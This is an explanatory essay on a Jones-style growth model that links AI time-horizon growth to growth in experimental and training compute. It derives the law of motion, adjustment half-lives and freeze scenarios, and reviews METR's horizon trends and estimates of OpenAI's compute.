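# Experimental Compute and Algorithmic Progress in a Jones-Style Growth Model of AI

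## What does the model explain, and what does it take from growth economics?

The Jones-style growth model of AI is a pair of equations that relates how fast AI systems improve to how fast their developers add computing power. Its central equation comes from the economics of long-run growth, where the economist Charles Jones used it to describe how research produces new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adapts the equation to estimate how much AI progress will slow if AI companies' computing power grows more slowly in the coming years than it has since about 2019. The model predicts a measure of AI ability devised by the research organisation METR.

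That measure had risen exponentially for six years when they wrote, and forecasters had begun to extrapolate the trend. METR itself expected on this basis that AI systems would handle month-long tasks (167 working hours) by 2030. Anyone who simply extrapolates the trend assumes that whatever has driven it will remain just as strong. Compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out, had also risen exponentially over the same period, but several analysts doubted that it could keep up the pace until 2030.

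### The quantities in the model

The model's output is the time horizon, written Y, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, though for some tasks it uses an estimate instead. AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives a system's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a system that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and almost none of the two-day tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

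A two-hour time horizon means that an AI system fails half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The system itself usually finishes far sooner. It can also fail at shorter tasks, so an employer cannot hand all of them over. The estimates are rough. At the start of 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These estimates come from software and research tasks, so a forecast of time horizon is mostly a forecast about software work. On tasks that require a system to look at a screen and operate a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

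The inputs are all amounts of compute, which Whitfill and colleagues divide by purpose. Training compute (C) is the computation used for a model's final training run. Experimental compute (E) is the computation used for trial runs and tests in the search for better algorithms. Research compute is the sum of the two, E + C, and excludes the compute a company uses to serve its customers. For example, if a company uses 10²⁷ operations on research in a year and 10²⁶ of them go into the final run of its new model, the other 9 × 10²⁶ are experimental compute. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assumed this same split, with training taking a tenth of research compute, based on an estimate of how OpenAI used its compute in 2024.

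Experiments raise algorithmic efficiency (A), the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of a unit of training compute (C). If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, A triples. Effective compute is the product AC. When A is 3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the baseline methods, for which A is 1.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines the two quantities in the same way but warns that the name "algorithmic" gives algorithms too much credit, because much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data. Some of the gain also seems to depend on scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The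 growth model uses a single number A, which multiplies small and large runs by the same factor, so it cannot represent a gain that depends on scale.

### Growth rates and elasticities

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications, so a quantity that doubles every seven months appears as a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. The growth rate of X is d log X/dt, where log is the natural logarithm. Time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its growth rate was therefore log 2 divided by 7/12 of a year, or roughly 1.19 per year, so it grew about 3.3-fold each year.

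Halving a growth rate means halving this slope. If compute has been quadrupling every year, at half the growth rate it doubles every year, so its annual increase falls from 300% to 100%, not to 150%. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the growth rate of effective compute AC is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of C. When training compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute rises twelvefold.

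An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. When the elasticity is constant, the two quantities are linked by a power function, Y = kX^γ, and the exponent γ is the elasticity. With γ = 0.5, a 1% rise in X raises Y by about 0.5%, and a fourfold rise in X doubles Y. On logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line with slope γ. Elasticities need not be constant. If each doubling of X raised Y by a smaller percentage than the last, the line would flatten.

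Elasticities are useful here because they convert one growth rate into another. If the elasticity of Y with respect to X is γ, and X grows at rate g, then Y grows at rate γg. In the AI model, the compute elasticity is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. From here on, γ refers only to this compute elasticity.

### Stylized facts

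Whitfill and colleagues rest their argument on two "stylized facts". A stylized fact is a broad empirical regularity, stated without its exceptions, that a model has to reproduce. The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed the best-known set in 1961. It includes the facts that output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, and that the ratio of capital to output has no trend. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, call consistency with Kaldor's set the minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

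Economists use such facts to rule out models. If capital grew faster than output forever in a model, its ratio of capital to output would keep rising, which is inconsistent with what Kaldor observed. The textbook growth model fits his observation because it has a balanced growth path, a state in which every variable grows at its own constant rate (possibly zero). On that path, total output and the capital stock grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant.

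Economists don't take the constancy literally. Herrendorf and colleagues stress that Kaldor's facts concern trends, around which an economy may fluctuate a good deal. They also point out that Kaldor's article contained no data and summarized patterns he had seen in other people's work. When they checked American and British figures from after the Second World War, the facts mostly held up, but growth in output per worker had slowed since the 1970s in both countries, and labour's share of American income had fallen since 1990. So even the standard example, which had some seventy years of data behind it, fits less well than it once did. The two facts about AI, that time horizon and research compute have each grown at a constant rate, were based on only six or seven years of data.

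### From Romer to Jones

The central equation comes out of an argument about where technology comes from. In the growth models of the 1950s, technological progress arrived from outside the model, and nobody in it had to pay for it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made progress the product of deliberate research. His starting point was that a design differs from an ordinary good, because once someone has paid to create it, any number of people can use it at the same time at no further cost. He wrote the production of new designs as

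dA/dt = δ · H · A

where A is the stock of designs, H is the human capital (roughly, trained people) at work in research, and δ is a constant for their productivity. A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on what is already known. Romer's illustration is an engineer of today and one of a century ago with the same education: the modern one gets more done, thanks to a hundred years of solved problems.

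Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH. If a thousand researchers produce growth of 2% a year, the same thousand will produce 2% a year forever, and two thousand will produce 4%. Romer assumed that research output is exactly proportional to A, and he acknowledged that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and he considered whether they ever would to be an empirical question.

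The evidence went against him. Jones (1995) observed that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development had grown exponentially while economic growth rates showed no upward trend at all. On Romer's equation, growth should have sped up along with the research workforce. In a companion article from the same year, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call its equation for new ideas the Jones law of motion. With I for the research input and θ for a constant, it is

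dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · I^λ

Lambda (λ) is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when research input rises by 1%. If λ is below 1, researchers get in each other's way, so doubling the staff less than doubles the flow of improvements. Beta (β) measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder as A rises. Romer's equation is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

If β is also 1, then once A has doubled, a team that used to improve it by 2% a year improves it by only 1%, and the team must double in size to get back to 2%. Research input therefore has to keep growing to sustain a constant growth rate, and in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as that input. Applying this to a whole economy, Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things like the growth of the population, which supplies the researchers.

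A quarter of a century later, Jones and three co-authors looked for the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms (Bloom et al., 2020, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*). They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and found that the number of researchers was rising and their productivity was falling almost everywhere. In their best-known example, computer chips, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

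Not everyone accepts that this shows ideas getting harder to find. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate, gives the example of American corn. From 1980 to 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Research productivity was therefore constant when measured in bushels, but it fell when measured in percentages, because annual growth slipped from 1.5% to 1%. Critics of Bloom and colleagues prefer to count in bushels. The choice is easier for AI, because algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier and only proportional gains matter. Clancy also reports the objection that progress comes mainly from wholly new technologies (the car rather than the faster horse), which a study of any single technology will miss. Bloom and colleagues' figures for health and company performance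 are a decent reply, because they span many successive technologies and show the same decline.

### What Whitfill, Snodin and Becker changed

Economists who use the law of motion have usually measured research input by the number of researchers or the money spent on them. Clancy explains that Bloom and colleagues instead divided research spending by a scientist's wage, so that money spent on equipment counts as if it had hired more people. Even this measure may be incomplete for software. Erdil and colleagues warn that measuring software research effort by the number of researchers may miss the growing computational resources used in experiments.

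Whitfill and colleagues went much further and made experimental compute the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The model leaves out research labour. That makes sense if a laboratory has more ideas than it has machines to try them on, because another researcher would only add ideas that have to wait for testing. Whitfill and colleagues defend the assumption as plausible and say it simplifies the algebra, but they concede that it is open to dispute. If research labour does not limit progress, then AI systems that do research cannot speed it up either. The model therefore excludes self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution to research speeds up AI progress while human labour and compute stay fixed. Its forecasts hold only for as long as compute is the bottleneck.

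The model also replaces economic output with time horizon. Its second equation is Y = F(AC), where time horizon Y depends on effective compute AC through a smooth function F whose shape is initially left open. Compute therefore affects time horizon both directly, through the training run, and indirectly, through the experiments that raise A. It is also a much less steady input than the one in Jones's model, a population of researchers, which grows slowly and predictably. An AI company's compute can multiply within a year and can stop multiplying when money or chips run short.

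Whitfill and colleagues derive from the two equations and the two stylized facts that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, provided that training and experiments keep constant shares of that compute. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months will double every fourteen.

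## How does the law of motion turn experiments into better algorithms?

Halving compute growth halves time horizon growth only if algorithmic progress slows down in step with experimental compute. In the model this follows from the law of motion. With its constant of proportionality written out as k, the law is

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is a flow, the amount by which algorithmic efficiency A rises per year. Experimental compute E is also a flow, measured in operations per year, while A is a stock. If a company stopped running experiments, E would drop to zero and A would stop rising, but the company would keep every improvement it had already found.

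### The two exponents

The exponent λ determines how much a company gains by running more experiments at once. Doubling E multiplies the flow of improvements by 2^λ, so the flow doubles if λ is 1 and rises by 41% if λ is 0.5. A value below 1 usually represents duplicated effort, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls "stepping on toes". A laboratory that runs a hundred trials one after another can use earlier results to plan each one, whereas if it runs all hundred at once, some will test ideas that the others would have ruled out. Whitfill and colleagues assume only that λ is positive, so it can also exceed 1, which would make sense if some improvements show up only in very large trials.

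Beta determines how past progress affects further progress. Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, written x from here on:

x = k · E^λ / A^β

If E stays the same, each doubling of A divides x by 2^β. The growth rate halves if β is 1 and falls by 29% if β is 0.5.

Economists often write the exponent on A as a single letter, φ (phi). Jones notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that the two versions are equivalent, with β = 1 − φ. The parameter φ describes absolute gains and β describes proportional ones, and these can move in opposite directions. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5. Once A has risen fourfold, the same experiments add twice as much to A each year as before, but A grows at half its old rate. When β is 1, φ is zero and the same experiments always add the same amount. When β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. In a calibration for the whole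 economy, Jones uses a β of about 3, taken from the case studies of Bloom and colleagues. Doubling A then cuts the absolute gain from a given research effort to a quarter.

At β = 0, as in Romer's equation, past progress has no effect on x, and constant experimental compute is enough for exponential growth. With a negative β, x rises as A rises, so algorithms would improve faster and faster even if a company ran the same experiments every year. If β were −0.5 and A were quadrupling annually at the start, A would reach infinity after about 17 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so a negative β could hold only for a limited time.

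Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same law to AI. In the simplest version of their model, β must be negative for algorithmic progress to speed up while outside inputs stay fixed. They report that studies of past progress in software and AI suggest β is positive, so a self-sustaining acceleration would need a further feedback loop, such as AI systems that do research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that β is positive.

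They also assume that both exponents are constant, which is harder to defend over a long period. Cunningham and colleagues let the exponents change, because some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. For example, if the low-level routines that run on a chip are already 50% efficient, engineers can at most double their efficiency. If much of today's progress comes from improvements like these, β will rise as they run out.

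### From a flow of experiments to a stock of improvements

The law gives the rate of change of A at each moment. To find A itself, one has to add up the changes. The first step is to multiply both sides by A^(β−1), which moves every A to the left:

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = k · E^λ

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. So A^β rises at the rate βkE^λ, which depends on experimental compute alone. Integrating from date 0 to date t gives

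A^β = A₀^β + βk ∫ E^λ dt

where A₀ is algorithmic efficiency at date 0. Erdil and colleagues, who derive the same solution, interpret the research input as a factor that scales time. A year in which E^λ is twice as high raises A^β by as much as two ordinary years.

The integral is the accumulated research input. Once it is large enough to make A₀^β negligible, A is proportional to it raised to the power 1/β. Doubling the accumulated input then quadruples A if β is 0.5, but raises A by only 41% if β is 2. The solution also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research input as the previous one.

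When λ is 1, the integral is cumulative experimental compute, the total number of operations the company has used for experiments since date 0. The timing of those experiments affects the final A only if λ differs from 1. Suppose a company has four units of compute for experiments, which it can use at one unit a year for four years or all in a single year. If λ is 1, both schedules lead to the same A, but the second gets there three years sooner. If λ is 0.5, the slow schedule yields an accumulated input of 4 (four years times the square root of 1), and the fast one yields 2 (one year times the square root of 4). Cumulative compute would therefore be a misleading measure of research for a company that had just expanded very quickly.

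### Growth at a constant rate

Now suppose that E grows at a constant rate g, as the second stylized fact implies when experiments take a constant share of research compute. The accumulated research input is then

∫ E^λ dt = (E^λ − E₀^λ) / (λg)

As E grows, the starting value E₀ soon stops mattering, and the accumulated total becomes proportional to the current value of E^λ. This is because, when growth is rapid, most of the total is recent. For example, if a company's experimental compute has long been quadrupling every year, it has used three quarters of all its experimental compute in the last twelve months. At its current rate, it could repeat every experiment it has ever run in less than nine months.

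The solution for A now simplifies. A^β is proportional to E^λ, so A is proportional to E^(λ/β), and

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · g

This is the balanced growth path for algorithms. The formula for x gives the same result. For x to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. If researchers are also an input, g becomes a weighted average of growth in compute and growth in labour.

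Neither k nor A₀ appears in the result. A laboratory that gets more out of each experiment has a higher k and therefore better algorithms at every date, but on the balanced path its algorithms improve no faster than those of a rival whose compute grows at the same rate. A one-off doubling of E speeds up progress for a while, and A ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been, then grows at the old rate. Only a lasting change in the growth of experimental compute permanently changes the growth of A, which is why Whitfill and colleagues express their forecasts in terms of growth rates.

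### How long the adjustment takes

The formula is exact only on the balanced path. When the growth of compute changes, A needs time to adjust, and the law of motion determines how much. Taking logarithms of the formula for x gives

log x = log k + λ log E − β log A

The rate of change of log E is g and that of log A is x, so differentiating gives (1/x) · dx/dt = λg − βx, or

dx/dt = x(λg − βx)

Growth in experiments raises x through the first term in the brackets, and the increasing difficulty of further gains lowers it through the second. Progress speeds up when A is growing more slowly than (λ/β)g, because the first term is then larger, and slows down when A is growing faster than that.

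Let u be the gap between x and its balanced value. The bracket equals −βu, and close to the balanced path the x in front of it is approximately (λ/β)g. Multiplying these gives du/dt ≈ −λg · u. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of

ln 2 / (λg)

Beta cancels out, so for a given λ it affects where the growth rate settles but not how quickly it gets there. The half-life is also the time in which E^λ doubles, so when λ is 1 it equals the doubling time of experimental compute. The half-life is exact for the doubling time of A, however large the gap, because 1/x follows a linear equation.

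If experimental compute quadruples every year, the gap between A's doubling time and its balanced-path value has a half-life of six months when λ is 1 and a year when λ is 0.5. Suppose λ/β is 1, close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI in an appendix. A then doubles every six months on the balanced path. Suppose also that A currently doubles every twelve months because compute used to grow more slowly. If λ is 1, the doubling time falls to nine months after half a year, 7.5 months after a year, and 6.4 months after two years. If λ is 0.5, these declines take twice as long, so the doubling time reaches 6.4 months after four years.

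Adjustment is far slower in the wider economy. American research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, according to figures that Erdil and colleagues take from Bloom and colleagues. That growth rate implies an adjustment half-life of about 13 years even if λ is 1, so economists can't assume that such an economy has already reached its steady state. Jones (2002) argued in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that rising education and research intensity put the United States far from its steady state.

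### Can forecasters ignore the adjustment?

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life at "on the order of months" because compute is growing so fast, and they use the balanced-path formula from then on. But the half-life depends on λ, which can't be determined from the growth rates they use to fit the model. If A and E have both grown at constant rates, dividing A's growth rate by E's gives only λ/β. A model with λ and β both at 1 fits the data exactly as well as one with both at 0.5, but its half-life is half as long.

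Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in American productivity data, where growth was only roughly constant. Productivity and research input had risen together so closely (the correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data provided about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They couldn't even reject a λ of zero, which would mean the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

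Erdil and colleagues got better estimates from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because its research input had varied more. Volunteers' computers test proposed changes to the program by playing games, and the number of tests completed per day served as the research input. This input is much like experimental compute, which makes Stockfish unusually close to the AI model. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. If λ were as low in AI, the half-life with compute quadrupling every year would be about 15 months.

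Stockfish is also an example of how assuming a balanced path can mislead. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives a return to research of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.82. With inputs growing at that pace and λ at 0.39, a deviation from the balanced growth rate has a half-life of around eight years, and the data span only eleven. A program that started out improving faster than its balanced rate would therefore still have been doing so at the end. A sudden jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, may also account for some of the difference between the two estimates.

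One chess program is weak evidence about AI laboratories, and estimates from other software fields are too imprecise to help much. Erdil and colleagues measured research input in computer vision by the number of authors publishing on it, and their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. With experimental compute quadrupling every year, this range corresponds to half-lives of 1 to 21 months.

The assumption is nonetheless fairly safe for the period since 2019. If experimental compute had quadrupled every year from 2019 to 2025, those six years would contain twelve half-lives at a λ of 1 and six at a λ of 0.5. Even at a λ of 0.29, about nine tenths of any initial gap would have closed. Slower growth lengthens these half-lives. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and if experimental compute grew at that rate, each half-life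 would be only about a sixth longer.

The assumption is weaker for a compute slowdown, which is what the model is meant to forecast. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the half-life would then be "slightly longer", but it is inversely proportional to g, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the half-life. Suppose experimental compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, with λ/β still at 1. Under the balanced-path formula, the doubling time of A jumps immediately from six months to twelve. Under the full law of motion, it lengthens gradually, reaching nine months after one year if λ is 1, or after two years if λ is 0.5.

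During this period algorithms improve faster than the formula implies, and the gain is permanent. In the long run, A is twice as high as the formula implies if λ is 1, and four times as high if λ is 0.5. These differences equal one and two years of algorithmic progress at the new, slower pace. If training compute slows to the same pace immediately, effective compute then quadruples every year, so a forecast that ignores the adjustment predicts that each time horizon will arrive six months too late if λ is 1, or a year too late if λ is 0.5. This error is modest if the slowdown delays the horizon by several years, but serious if the delay is only a year or two.

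Other delays increase the error. Whitfill and colleagues point out that a company also needs time to turn new compute into better algorithms and to train and release a model that uses them. After a slowdown, products would therefore keep improving at the old rate for a while longer, whatever the value of λ.

### What happens when experimental compute stops growing

The balanced-path formula is least accurate when compute stops growing altogether. With g at zero, the formula has A stop improving on the day of the freeze. But the company is still running experiments, as many per year as before, and the law of motion has them yielding improvements for as long as they continue. The half-life is now infinite, and the adjustment equation reduces to dx/dt = −βx². If x₀ is the growth rate on the day of the freeze, the solution is

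x = x₀ / (1 + βx₀t)

and adding up this growth over time gives

A = A₀ · (1 + βx₀t)^(1/β)

Algorithmic efficiency rises without limit, but as a power of time instead of exponentially. If β is 1, it rises linearly, and if β is 0.5, it rises roughly with the square of time. Jones finds the same pattern in an economy with a constant population, where living standards rise without limit but their growth rate slows over time.

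The table assumes that on the day of the freeze, A equals 1 and is quadrupling annually. Each growth figure is how much A would increase over a year at the pace it had reached by the date listed.

| Years after the freeze | A if β = 1 | Yearly growth | A if β = 0.5 | Yearly growth | A if compute had kept quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300% | 1 | 300% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 79% | 2.9 | 127% | 4 |
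| 2 | 3.8 | 44% | 5.7 | 79% | 16 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 19% | 20 | 36% | 1,024 |
| 10 | 15 | 10% | 63 | 19% | about 1 million |

Most of the slowdown comes early. With β at 1, the growth rate x halves in under nine months, and each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. Ten years of constant experimental compute then yield a 15-fold improvement, which the old growth would have produced in just under two years. With β at 0.5, they yield a 63-fold improvement, which would have taken three years at the old growth rate. If λ equals β in each case, these two columns describe laboratories with identical records up to the freeze. Data from steady growth therefore leave the outcome of a ten-year freeze uncertain by a factor of about four.

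If experimental compute shrinks steadily, A does have a ceiling. Jones derives it for a declining population, which finds fewer and fewer ideas. If growth starts at 1% and the population falls by 1% a year, he calculates that income per person would level off at 60–90% above today's. The same formula can be applied to an AI company that halves its experimental compute every year after a period in which A quadrupled annually. Its algorithms would never become more than three times as efficient as they were when the cuts began if λ and β are both 1, or more than nine times as efficient if both are 0.5.

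## Have AI time horizons and research compute grown at constant rates?

Steady growth is easier to check for time horizons than for research compute, because METR regularly tests new AI models and publishes the results, while AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and colleagues had to estimate OpenAI's research compute from its spending.

### Time horizons up to early 2025

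The first stylized fact comes from METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which tested 12 leading models on 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The paper fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date, which gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At an 80% success rate, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days.

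The slope of this line is more certain than any single horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that AI systems find unusually easy, every model's horizon would be too high. But on a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises the whole line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

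But the newest models were already above the trend line. o3's time horizon was so far above it that chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the models released in 2024 separately, they found a doubling time of only 143 days.

### A faster trend since 2024

In January, METR (2026) replaced its tests with a larger version called Time Horizon 1.1. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old version. The table gives the doubling time on both versions, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reports them. The last column shows the new doubling times as annual growth.

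| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Annual growth on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. A single line through all of them fits slightly less well than it did on the original tasks.

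The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date, which it would not do if the trend were a straight line. The last row exaggerates the change, however. METR puts the horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of a November 2023 version at 3.6 minutes. By this measure the best models hardly improved in 2023, so a line that begins in 2024 starts from a low point and includes all of the catching up.

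A fairer comparison is between the periods before and after the first GPT-4. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and METR credits with a horizon of 12 hours. Growth over shorter recent periods was similar or slightly faster. The horizon doubled every four months from o3 to Opus 4.6, and METR reported about sixfold growth in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

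Results on SWE-bench Verified also show rapid progress in 2024. This benchmark is a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, with estimates of how long each would take a programmer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. They suspect that the time estimates are too low for the easier problems, which would make growth look faster than it was. The benchmark therefore supports a faster trend, but the true doubling time was probably longer than 70 days.

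### Could the acceleration be a measurement error?

Part of the steeper trend comes from METR's new tasks, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it regards the new suite as better overall.

The January figures also contained a mistake, which METR (2026) corrected in March. The software that fits METR's S-shaped curves penalized steep ones, so every curve came out too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or little more than a month of progress at the recent pace, so the January doubling times are only slightly too short.

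Errors in task length could be a bigger problem. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. According to METR, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest will tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One statistical correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

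Even a 60% reduction would not by itself restore the old trend. It would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just under five and lengthen the doubling time since the first GPT-4 to 5.5 months, still well short of 7.3. GPT-2's horizon is also uncertain. In a note on the measure's limits, METR says it could be anywhere from half a second to three seconds, and that the long-run slope would be much the same either way. The uncertainty matters more for whether the trend broke. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 falls to 5.6 months. A single straight line could then still fit, but only if GPT-2's horizon and the recent ones were both near the bottom of their ranges.

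The trend very probably steepened around 2024. A doubling time of seven months describes 2019 to early 2025 fairly well, which is the period Whitfill and colleagues had in mind, but horizons have since grown about one and a half times as fast. With so few models, it's hard to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. Either way, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth now depends on the years used to calculate it.

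METR's task suite is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. No task in it takes a person longer than 30 hours, and a handful of tasks can shift a strong model's result. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to a little over seven if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, mainly because the model did very well on a few public ones. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of those tasks.

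In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no more models by early September. The evidence for the faster trend therefore comes from models released up to about February 2026, and these tests cannot show whether that trend has continued.

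### How Whitfill and colleagues measured OpenAI's compute

The second stylized fact is based on a series for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, derived from the company's spending. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it had to file Form 990, an annual US tax return that lists expenses. Whitfill and colleagues combined these returns with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending. They left out the cost of serving customers, which Epoch AI reports separately. For 2018 and 2022, they assumed this cost was zero. That assumption is safe for 2018 but less so for 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

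Some of the spending figures are estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute spending $5 billion. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion.

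To convert dollars into arithmetic operations, Whitfill and colleagues reversed a method from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, who had estimated the cost of training runs from their compute. The reversed calculation is

operations = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, peak speed is in operations per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed that the chip achieves in practice. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At $2 an hour and 25% utilization, $5 billion buys about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

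Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. These guesses considerably affect the estimated level of compute. If the price ranges from $1.50 to $3 and utilization from 15% to 35%, $5 billion buys between 0.9 × 10²⁷ and 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations, a nearly fivefold range.

The growth rate is less sensitive, because an error that multiplies every year's figure by the same factor doesn't change the slope. Whitfill and colleagues say only that the slope is nearly the same as that of time horizon, which implies growth of roughly 3.3-fold a year. A fivefold error in 2018 that had disappeared by 2025 would change this figure to about 2.6-fold or 4.1-fold, depending on its direction. The data are good enough to show very rapid growth, but a moderate change in the growth rate could easily go unnoticed.

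### Other measures of compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues consider training compute the best available evidence for their second fact, because Epoch AI has estimated it for many models. Training compute in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Other measures show slower growth.

| Measure | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | up to 2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
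| OpenAI's compute for all purposes | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's research compute | 2018 to 2025 | about 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| World stock of AI chips | recent trend | about 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| OpenAI's research compute | 2024 to 2025 | 2.3- to 3-fold | 8–10 months |

The second row comes from OpenAI's disclosures of the power available to its data centres, which tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that total computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the two years. This capacity includes the chips that serve customers.

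The world's stock of chips is an even less reliable guide to research compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, close to the longer-run trend, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of it. It puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if its share rises, as OpenAI's has recently, so its research compute need not follow the global figure. Epoch AI also cautions that there is too little evidence to draw stable trend lines for individual companies or for the world.

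The first and third rows are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's final training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year while its research compute grew 3.3-fold, final runs' share of research compute would have risen by more than a third every year. A share of 10% in 2024 would imply less than 2% in 2018. Evidence from other developers suggests that final runs used to take a larger share than they do now. Either the OpenAI series understates the growth of its research compute, or the trend in large training runs does not apply to OpenAI over this period.

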